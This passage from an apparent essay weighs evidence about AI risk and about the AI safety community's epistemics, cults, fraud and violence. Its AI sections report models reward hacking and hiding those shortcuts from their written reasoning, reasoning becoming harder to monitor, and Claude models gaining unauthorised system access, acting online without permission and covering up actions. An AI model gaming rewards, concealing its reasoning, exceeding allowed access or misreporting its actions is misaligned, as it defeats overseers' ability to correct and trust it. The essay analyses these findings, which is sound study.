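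Even people who fear AI agree that today's models behave quite well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (LessWrong, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, calls most of them "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want if they knew more and thought longer, he would find it a close call but would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future models.

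The source of the good behaviour matters too. Developers usually train a model in three stages. It first learns to predict text, then imitates examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then tries things and gets rewards (reinforcement learning). Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that the first two stages seem to produce most of the traits that matter for Gemini's safety, which surprised the researchers. If an AI gets its character mainly by imitating people, Mechanize's picture of human-like motives looks more plausible. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. It would also be less reassuring if developers came to rely more on reinforcement learning.

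### A penalty that hid the problem

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch problems. One common problem is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, it might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too, so the model was penalised for writing about them. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google didn't use the run to make any product.

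Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by these words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number of silent ones went from about 11 to

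0.364 × 126 ≈ 46,

so it roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was out of the penalty's reach, it went on mentioning them about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

This is strong evidence for one part of the premise about training. Developers wanted models to take fewer shortcuts, but the models learned to mention them less instead, because training can reward or punish only what the scoring system detects. It's much weaker evidence that models form secret plans, since the penalty made certain sentences less likely, which could happen without any intent to hide anything.

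Yudkowsky doesn't deserve much credit for predicting reward hacking either. A reader of Mechanize's essay found an example in a 1998 paper, written before MIRI existed, about teaching a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it kept collecting rewards by riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Mechanize also expects reward hacking to be a real problem, so another example is little evidence for one theory over the other.

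The silent shortcuts matter more for the premise that alignment has to work on the first critical try. Researchers hope to learn about dangerous behaviour from weaker models, which is easier if they can read what a model is thinking. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's thinking may be getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on tools that look at the activity inside a model's network, which could help developers notice things that the model doesn't write down. If these tools fail, developers may learn less from each generation of models about the next.

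### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, some models misbehaved outside invented scenarios. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had let them reach the internet. In a fourth case, Britain's AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In all four cases, the testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking.

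Anthropic blames its own security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In October it published a report, listed on its *Alignment* page, with more examples of unintended actions from tests and its own everyday use of Claude. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

These incidents resemble the robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch the coffee. They are fairly strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes break rules and harm people to achieve an ordinary goal, which is the mildest form of the premise about survival and resources. But they only weakly support the claim that AIs have long-term goals of their own, because the harm Anthropic describes came from models pursuing their immediate tasks too single-mindedly.

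It's hard to tell from incidents alone whether models are getting worse. If an AI seriously breaks the rules in one task out of 100,000, it will do so about 10 times in a million tasks and 1,000 times in a hundred million. Companies now give AIs far more tasks, and more freedom to do damage, than they did two years ago. The number of incidents can therefore grow even if the rate stays the same or falls.

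They are a problem for Mechanize, though. In 2025 it wrote that the most plausible future risks are those with "direct precedents in existing AI systems", and gave flattery and reward hacking as examples. By that standard, the most plausible risks now include AIs breaking into other people's computers and trying to conceal what they've done. Mechanize can still say that we "rarely, if ever" catch an AI plotting to kill everyone.

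### Does good training carry over?

Mechanize thinks AI training is more like raising a child than like evolution. If you raise someone in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, they will probably think so too. S.K. answers that cultures have also condemned sex outside marriage, but have been less successful at preventing it. People often learn what they should say about a rule without learning to follow it when they are tempted.

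Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways of training older Claude models to behave better in fictional dilemmas. The obvious method, training a model on cases like those in the test, improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better. The model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's "constitution", in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

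Yudkowsky would expect the obvious method to fail as it did, with the model learning to do well on a test without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere, while the success of the advice training fits Mechanize's view. Overall, the result is moderate evidence against the strong claim that training can't shape an AI's motives in new situations. However, the models were not superintelligent, and misbehaving in a fictional dilemma would not have given them any real power.

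Seven months later Lindsey was less encouraging, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports Yudkowsky's view, and it is stronger evidence because it comes from a company with good reason to want its training to work. Both findings can be true, because some methods can generalize well even if most don't.

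Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. It searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tried again. For all ten, it found fixes that improved scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. This supports Mechanize's view that developers can find and patch problems, and suggests that AIs could soon do much of the patching. But Kutasov and colleagues had already seen training improve a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere, so these fixes need testing on problems that Claude wasn't trying to solve.

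### What should change your mind?

Some results would make the case for catastrophe considerably stronger:

- A model pursues the same unwanted goal in many unrelated tasks, and does so mainly when it has reason to think nobody is watching. This would be much more worrying than a model that cheats to finish whatever task it has.
- Fixes that work on one generation of models fail more and more often on stronger ones.
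- Tools that look inside a model find plans to deceive its developers, and training against those plans makes them harder to find without removing them.

Others would make it weaker:

- Serious misbehaviour becomes rarer per task as models grow more capable and get more freedom, including in situations that the people who trained them had never seen.
- Researchers secretly train bad goals into some models, and a separate team reliably finds and removes them.
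- Models turn down real opportunities to gain money or computing power against their instructions, when they have good reason to believe they would succeed.

It would help if both sides made their predictions before a training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Its authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris's Redwood Research, hope measurements will give people common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. For example, Yudkowsky and Barnett could each predict how often a model will deceive its users after another month of training, then compare their predictions with the result.

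## Can such a close community catch its own errors?

Many AI safety researchers have worked for the same few organisations, taken money from the same funders and argued on the same websites. Some live together. This helps them share ideas quickly, including ideas that may be wrong.

### An ethnography of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, had been meeting effective altruists since she was a graduate student in Berkeley. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving the movement large sums, and she wanted to know how its ideas about AI might spread. With four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, she wrote *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). It is a kind of ethnography, which asks how people in AI safety produce knowledge and pass it on. Ahmed and her colleagues started from the projects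 that Bankman-Fried's foundation had paid for, and described four channels:

- Online community-building: Forums introduce newcomers to the ideas, and career advisers such as 80,000 Hours point them towards jobs.
- Forecasting: Predictions and surveys supply numbers that journalists and politicians can quote.
- Research papers: People often post their work on a forum without peer review, and others soon build on it.
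- Prize competitions: In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform the foundation's basic assumptions about AI. Then Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, and Beckstead told entrants that they probably wouldn't get paid.

Ahmed worries that everyone will end up thinking alike. A student can learn the arguments on a forum, get a grant from someone who already accepts them, and publish for readers who accept them too. Most of the people she came across had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and they had read the same few books. But in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she says that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest and that not all considered themselves effective altruists.

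Cancer researchers also have conferences, job boards and prizes, so the four channels don't show that anything is wrong. Ahmed's evidence about disclosure is more troubling. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she reports that forum users have advised each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. If people hide those links, a reader may count two organisations as independent sources when they aren't.

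Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thinks the community is too varied to dismiss as insular. It has members all over the world, including lawyers, philosophers and the engineers who build AI. But Frazier counts almost anyone with serious fears about AI as a member, so the community looks more varied than the group Ahmed studied.

Ahmed's own paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The editors gathered work that had struggled to get published elsewhere, and one of them told Hendrix that the contributors then reviewed each other's papers. Critics of a close community can form one too, though that doesn't make their papers wrong.

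### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

AI ethics is the study of harms that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match. Some of its researchers accuse AI safety of distracting people from these harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often researchers in the two fields write papers together.

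The study used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classed authors by whether their papers matched only safety keywords, only ethics keywords or both. By its count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

That number leaves out authors who matched both sets of keywords, and they make up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller also found that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. The three percentages fit together if, in every 100 collaborations, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each, which leaves no room for collaborations with authors who matched both. The specialists are divided, since only about half of their collaborations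 would stay within one field if they chose partners at random. But by this measure, most people who published repeatedly had written about both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few well-connected authors hold the two fields together. To test this, they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors and measured again:

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
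|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between the fields that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest routes that pass through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety and ethics authors within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows hardly change, so the network would depend on a few people however you divided it. The third row is better evidence of a gap, but people can read each other's work without writing papers together. The study also covers only conference papers, so it offers little evidence about LessWrong, where many rationalists publish.

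Silva (2026) found in *Whose Safety?* that safety papers grew from 0.5% of those accepted at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. However, Silva gave each paper a single label and put discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias could not count as a safety paper. Silva's finding that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements is more telling, because researchers who test models only by computer may miss harms they would hear about from the people affected.

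### Life outside the university

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how AI safety research grew up outside universities. Academics long considered it "very fringe", and safety researchers found academic publishing too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world".

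David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because colleagues are likely to miss the same mistakes. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers from the safety world keep reinventing existing methods.

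Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute have compared research on scheming AIs to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace thought his chimpanzee, Nim, was making sentences. He discovered his mistake by going back to the videotapes, where he saw that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield's group takes the danger from AI seriously, but warns that a small set of researchers who already expect AIs to go rogue may read too much into what models do.

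More peer review would be of limited help. Reviewers are busy and unpaid, and some now hand the job to ChatGPT. Reviewers have also approved many bad psychology papers, including some that rationalists had built on.

### The replication crisis

In 2015 a group of about 270 researchers reported that they had repeated 100 experiments from leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did.

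The crisis cast doubt on parts of the Sequences and on even more of what their readers had written. Studies of "priming" did especially badly. Some of these had claimed, for example, that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. Many of the biases that Yudkowsky wrote about held up better. When 36 groups of participants went through 13 well-known effects in a 2014 project, two kinds of priming disappeared, but anchoring came out even stronger than before. (Anchoring means that an irrelevant number, such as one from a spinning wheel, pulls people's estimates towards it.)

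Psychologists exposed most of these failures by repeating the experiments. The rationalists had trusted published studies like everyone else but, to their credit, they accepted the new results and changed what they did.

Before the crisis, many rationalists hoped that people could become more rational by learning about biases and practising techniques on their own, as CFAR taught. Later they put more emphasis on finding the truth together by criticising each other. Your friends will probably notice when you are being unfair to someone you dislike, even if you don't. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, replaced CFAR at the centre of the community.

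In theory, open argument favours true beliefs, because it is usually easier to find good arguments for something true. But this works only if someone in the group disagrees, and people also adopt beliefs because they are simple or flattering, or because someone they admire holds them.

Rationalists also learned from the crisis that a layperson who checks a study's sample size can sometimes judge it better than a psychology professor. They became more willing to disagree with experts, even though the crisis had also given them reason to doubt their own thinking.

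### Do the safeguards work?

Several of the community's errors were corrected on its own forums. On LessWrong, Matthew Barnett showed that Yudkowsky's book had Japan's economic history wrong, and Elliott Thornley showed that widely cited theorems about rational agents didn't exist. Neither suffered for it. But Barnett's correction came six years after the book was published, although anyone could have looked up the official figures. An economist reviewing the manuscript would probably have done so.

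Effective altruists have also twice offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of their work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest like the one that Bankman-Fried's collapse had ended, and split $225,000 among six essays about AI. One argued that evolution provides no evidence that AIs will suddenly turn on us, and another was titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*.

Betting, a third safeguard, forces both sides to say exactly what they expect. Anna Dreber and colleagues let researchers bet on whether 41 psychology studies would replicate, and the market prices correctly predicted the result 71% of the time. But Christiano and Yudkowsky found that betting works badly for predictions about the end of the world.

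Money, friendship and jargon all work against these safeguards. Open Philanthropy, which pays for much of the field, is also the main funder of Transformer. It deserves credit for supporting a publication that criticises its circle, but this also shows how hard it is to find a critic outside that circle. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he was choosing people for his team, it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. To join the AI Alignment Forum, people have to earn its members' trust, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment isn't enough.

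Insiders make similar complaints. *We are incredibly homogenous* accuses effective altruist organisations of preferring inexperienced people who share their values to outside experts who don't. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises the concern that some newcomers are confused by the arguments but leave believing the conclusions, which increases agreement without adding evidence. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom*, by an AI safety researcher who gives AI more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, argues that effective altruists are wrong about how well forums and peer review work. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts what mistakes their field had made, and common answers included insularity and too little independent thinking.

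The community seems fairly good at catching errors that a clever reader can check from a desk, like a wrong growth rate or a misquoted theorem. It is probably much worse at catching errors in assumptions that nearly all its members share, because they won't think to check them.

### A code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, including that an independent team should verify important claims and that researchers should list what they don't know and how much risk remains. Because some details are dangerous or commercially secret, the code has four levels of disclosure. It is meant to let outsiders check the reasons behind a claim that an AI is safe, but it doesn't certify that the claim is true.

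As a first test, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Ten papers is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers had such a check, a random ten would include none about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). The test is also rather harsh on new papers, because nobody has had time to replicate them. Looking for replications a few years after publication would be fairer.

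A code like this is hard to introduce because a company that adopts it alone will publish more slowly than its rivals and admit to more problems, but funders and conferences could require it of everyone. METR's investigation of Anthropic is the sort of outside check that Navaie wants, though METR has hired people from AI companies and effective altruist organisations. An audit by people who had never been part of these groups would be more convincing, if they knew enough to do it.

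### The argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much more hostile criticism. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists hope that our descendants will settle space as new kinds of beings, and singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument, which goes roughly like this:

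1. The first eugenicists, who followed Francis Galton, wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. In the 1990s a second wave hoped to improve people within a single generation, using genetic engineering and other new technology.
3. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, and the other six movements have close ties to it and share many members.
4. The old prejudices survive in these movements, for example in their preoccupation with IQ.
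5. People from these movements founded and paid for the leading AI companies, so ideals that come from eugenics are driving the race to build AGI.

Parts of this are well supported. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the extropians' mailing list that used a racial slur and claimed that black people are less intelligent. DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through Yudkowsky.

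The third step is the weakest. Effective altruism owes more to Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment and to two hedge-fund analysts looking for good charities than to Huxley. Brennan concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label can help outsiders see what many people in Silicon Valley take for granted. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that slowing it will cost lives. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

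Torres told Hendrix that many employees of AI companies reject these ideologies or don't know about them. Torres also thinks the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do. That was easier to believe in 2024, before Anthropic was earning tens of billions of dollars a year.

Torres has a better point about the word "extinction". Some longtermists count our distant descendants as part of humanity, even if they are digital minds. By that definition, our species could disappear without humanity going extinct, which isn't what most people expect from a promise to prevent extinction. Readers have reason to ask which meaning a writer intends. But most of the case for AI catastrophe is about machines killing the people alive today, and that doesn't depend on the definition.

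Gebru and Torres fear that longtermists will sacrifice living people for an imagined paradise. Brennan answers that Torres has found little evidence of longtermists doing anything extreme, and mostly objects to things every movement does, such as raising money and advising governments. In Brennan's view, the two sides mainly disagree about facts, since anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

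### Does a bad origin make an idea false?

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Galton invented the statistical concept of correlation, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, did much to develop the significance tests that scientists use today. Roytburg and Miller used such tests to study AI ethics, and Fisher's politics don't make their results wrong.

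An idea's origin matters if your only reason to believe it is that somebody else does. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that your building is on fire, and then you hear a neighbour shout "Fire!" You believe he is four times as likely to shout this when there is a fire as when there isn't, so the odds of a fire rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. Then you learn that he shouts "Fire!" every morning. His shout is therefore not evidence either way, and your estimate should return to 5% rather than drop to zero.

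Similarly, if rationalists would have come to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is not evidence that it is. Readers can still examine their arguments and the experiments.

Gebru and Torres use the history of eugenics mainly to explain why people want to build AGI and who gets hurt along the way, and an idea's origins are relevant to that. They also make a good argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against its intended use, so they can't adequately test a system that is supposed to do everything. Yudkowsky would probably agree with much of this argument.

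Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo admits that he lacks the background to judge how dangerous AI is. It makes sense for someone in his position to trust a warning less when it comes from people whose other ideas he finds absurd. He is right, though, that his distrust doesn't make AI safe. He can also listen to people who came to fear AI by another route, such as Geoffrey Hinton.

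## What happened when people acted on extreme conclusions?

Most people who think AI may kill everyone respond by changing jobs, giving money or arguing online. But prosecutors have accused people on the fringes of the rationalist community of murder, and a jury convicted effective altruism's most famous donor of fraud. People also commit murder and fraud without philosophical reasons, so each case raises the question of what the reasoning contributed.

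### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group of vegan anarchists. The name comes from Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. The authorities describe LaSota as the leader. Her lawyers say she rejects the group's name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). News reports link the group to six deaths, including those of two members. By late 2026, no court had convicted anyone over any of the deaths.

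| Who died | What prosecutors allege | Where the case stands |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, November 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot Borhanian in self-defence | Trial set for January 2027 |
| Rita and Richard Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle took part in killing them | Murder charges since June 2026; she denies involvement |
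| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder killed him to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack | Awaiting trial as of February 2026 |
| David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, who was travelling with Bauckholt, opened fire when agents stopped their car | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

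The cases have moved slowly. At the start of 2026, seven members faced charges in three states, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The California trial was delayed partly because a judge suspended Dao's case over doubts that Dao was fit to stand trial (Courthouse News, *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns*, 2025). In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyers are challenging the official account of the shooting (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). The court held its first hearing in more than a year that September (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). As of June 2026, prosecutors had charged LaSota with gun, trespassing and other offences, but not with any killing.

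In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan is sure that an argument led to the violence, and blames an obscure version of decision theory on which you should always escalate when somebody threatens you. The theory grew out of Yudkowsky's work on agents who can predict each other. If a blackmailer knows that you will never pay, he has no reason to blackmail you, so it can be rational to commit to refusing even when paying would be cheaper.

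Suppose giving in to a threat does you 10 units of harm and fighting does you 100. If your reputation for fighting deters 95% of potential threats, always fighting does an average of 5 units of harm per potential threat, half as much as always giving in. If it deters only half of them, the average is 50. The policy is better than giving in only when it deters more than 90% of threats. The theory may be fine for agents who can read each other's source code, but it is a terrible guide to a rent dispute or a traffic stop, because landlords haven't studied their tenants' decision theory and police officers have their own policy of escalating.

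Brennan admits that anything an outsider writes about the group is speculative, since it has no former members to interview, and treats some of the charges as if prosecutors had already proved them. There are also simpler explanations. Lind had sued the group for unpaid rent, and people sometimes kill witnesses for reasons unrelated to decision theory. Mental illness may also have contributed. Leatham's court filings show her devotion to veganism and an apparent refusal to accept California's courts as legitimate, but also raise questions about her mental competency, according to Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025). A judge has ordered an evaluation of LaSota's fitness for trial.

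Brennan's best evidence is that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, neither a leader's threats nor months of isolation with the group can easily explain it, which suggests that the ideas played a larger part.

CFAR had stopped inviting LaSota to events after several staff members raised concerns, and in 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside one of its retreats. Excluding her may have protected people at the workshops, but it also left her and her friends with fewer people who might have talked them out of their ideas.

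### Demons at Leverage Research

Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, harmed people but killed no one. Its staff wanted a complete theory of the mind and started with one they called Connection Theory. They charted how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they were only annoyed that day.

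When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, the researchers tried massage-like "bodywork" and other alternative practices. They came to think mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions, and they used "demons" as a metaphor for these processes. Over time, many of them began to take the occult seriously. They had to work around each other's beliefs about demons to decide whose turn it was to fetch the groceries, and rival factions eventually fought each other with rituals.

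Each step was fairly small, and the first ones were reasonable, since people pick up moods from each other's faces. But nobody checked the later steps against anything outside the group. The staff lived together, dated each other and often relied on Leverage for food, housing and therapy. The research teams also kept their work secret from one another, so the saner teams couldn't correct the others. Teams with outside goals, such as the one that built a cryptocurrency, stayed more normal than those that spent ten hours at a time analysing each other's minds.

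Brennan also describes Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader convinced some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice to cure him was therefore worthwhile. This reasoning is an expected-value calculation with invented numbers. For example, if you accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that he'll do a billion dollars' worth of good, spending a million dollars' worth of his friends' time on him seems justified.

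Brennan, who interviewed ten people connected with such groups, thinks they form partly because the Sequences promise too much. The Sequences attract people who hope to fix their lives and help save the world, including many who are mentally ill, poor or cut off from their families. The community then teaches them to act on their beliefs even when this means breaking rules, and to distrust ordinary experts. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, says that some of them outsource their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities".

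The beliefs alone can't explain what went wrong, though. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house, and he got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program, got a job and now donates to charity. His housemates were learning to drive and writing blog posts, so they could tell whether they were succeeding.

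Brennan's interviewees included former partners and friends, which probably made them more candid but also makes the sample hard to generalise from.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's double or nothing

Effective altruism shaped Sam Bankman-Fried's career from the start. While he was a student at MIT, William MacAskill suggested he could do a lot of good by earning money and giving it away. Bankman-Fried went on to found the trading firm Alameda Research and then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by early 2022 he was worth more than $20 billion on paper.

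That March, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would take an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats.

The same bet with money shows what he was agreeing to. Each round multiplies your expected wealth by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. If you stake everything ten times in a row:

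Expected wealth = 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times what you started with

Chance of having anything left = 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.12%

If you stake everything on ten double-or-nothing bets in a row, each with a 51% chance of winning, your expected wealth rises by about 22%, but you have a 99.88% chance of ending up with nothing. The average rises only because about one player in 840 finishes with 1,024 times the original stake. Maximizing expected wealth means betting everything again after every win, so anyone who always does this will eventually lose everything.

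Most people would refuse the bet because a second million dollars is worth less to them than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that this hardly applies to someone who gives the money away, since there is always another person to help. Professional gamblers often use the Kelly criterion instead, which maximises the long-run growth rate of their money. At these odds, they would stake 2% of their current money in each round. Their expected gain over ten rounds would be only about 0.4%, but even ten losses in a row would leave them with 82% of their money.

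His argument was weak even for a donor. A field as small as AI safety couldn't have spent a second $20 billion as usefully as the first. He was also risking the reputations of everyone who had taken his money.

FTX secretly let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, use customers' deposits, which went on investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and he received a 25-year sentence. His customers had never agreed to risk their deposits this way. If Alameda's investments did well, its owners would get the profits, and if they did badly, the customers would bear much of the loss. Anyone who can gamble with other people's money faces the same temptation, whatever their views on ethics.

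The strongest evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried's philosophy mattered comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda. She testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no good justification, and that all that mattered was producing the most good. But Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him. Shortly after FTX collapsed, he also told the journalist Kelsey Piper that he had talked about ethics partly for the sake of his reputation, though he later said he had meant corporate public relations.

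Bankman-Fried's reasoning probably explains why he took such enormous risks, and it may have made stealing easier to excuse. His ability to steal had more to do with weak controls and trusting investors. Bernie Madoff stole from his clients for decades without a utilitarian rationale. Several effective altruists who shared most of Bankman-Fried's ideas about doing good quit Alameda in 2018 because they didn't trust how he ran it, and *Time* reported that some of them had warned the movement's leaders.

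### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that he had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development.

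PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all other violence, and people in AI safety were generally quick to do the same. Much of the support for the attack came from outside the field, with Reddit and Instagram users joking about it and asking where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. Within two days, police also arrested two people for shooting at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama, so fear of superintelligence is not the only reason somebody might attack an AI executive.

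Ben Garfinkel warned in 2022 that people who took Yudkowsky's most extreme estimates on trust might do something harmful. Someone who is certain that a company is about to kill eight billion people can see burning down the house of the company's head as the lesser evil.

The conclusion doesn't follow even from Yudkowsky's premises, because hurting one executive wouldn't stop the rival companies. A ban would need public support, which terrorism would probably reduce. Yudkowsky has always opposed attacks by individuals, but in his 2023 *Time* article he wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. A state enforcing a treaty is very different from a man with a bottle of petrol, but a frightened reader might not care about the difference.

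Some campaigners have been more careless. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, and points out that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because few climate activists say that everyone will be dead within ten years.

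### Are these harms more common here?

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but are dysfunctional in more interesting ways. This can't be checked, because Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen very strange rationalist groups but nobody has a comparable count for churches, start-ups or other political movements of a similar size.

Even the killings are hard to interpret. If Zizians committed all four murders that prosecutors suspect them of, they averaged one a year from 2022 to 2025. That is 10 murders per 100,000 people a year if the rationalist community has 10,000 members, and 1 if it has 100,000. The American rate is roughly five to seven. Counting from 2009, when LessWrong opened, would cut either estimate by about three-quarters. Most rationalists would also say that the Zizians had left the community years before the killings.

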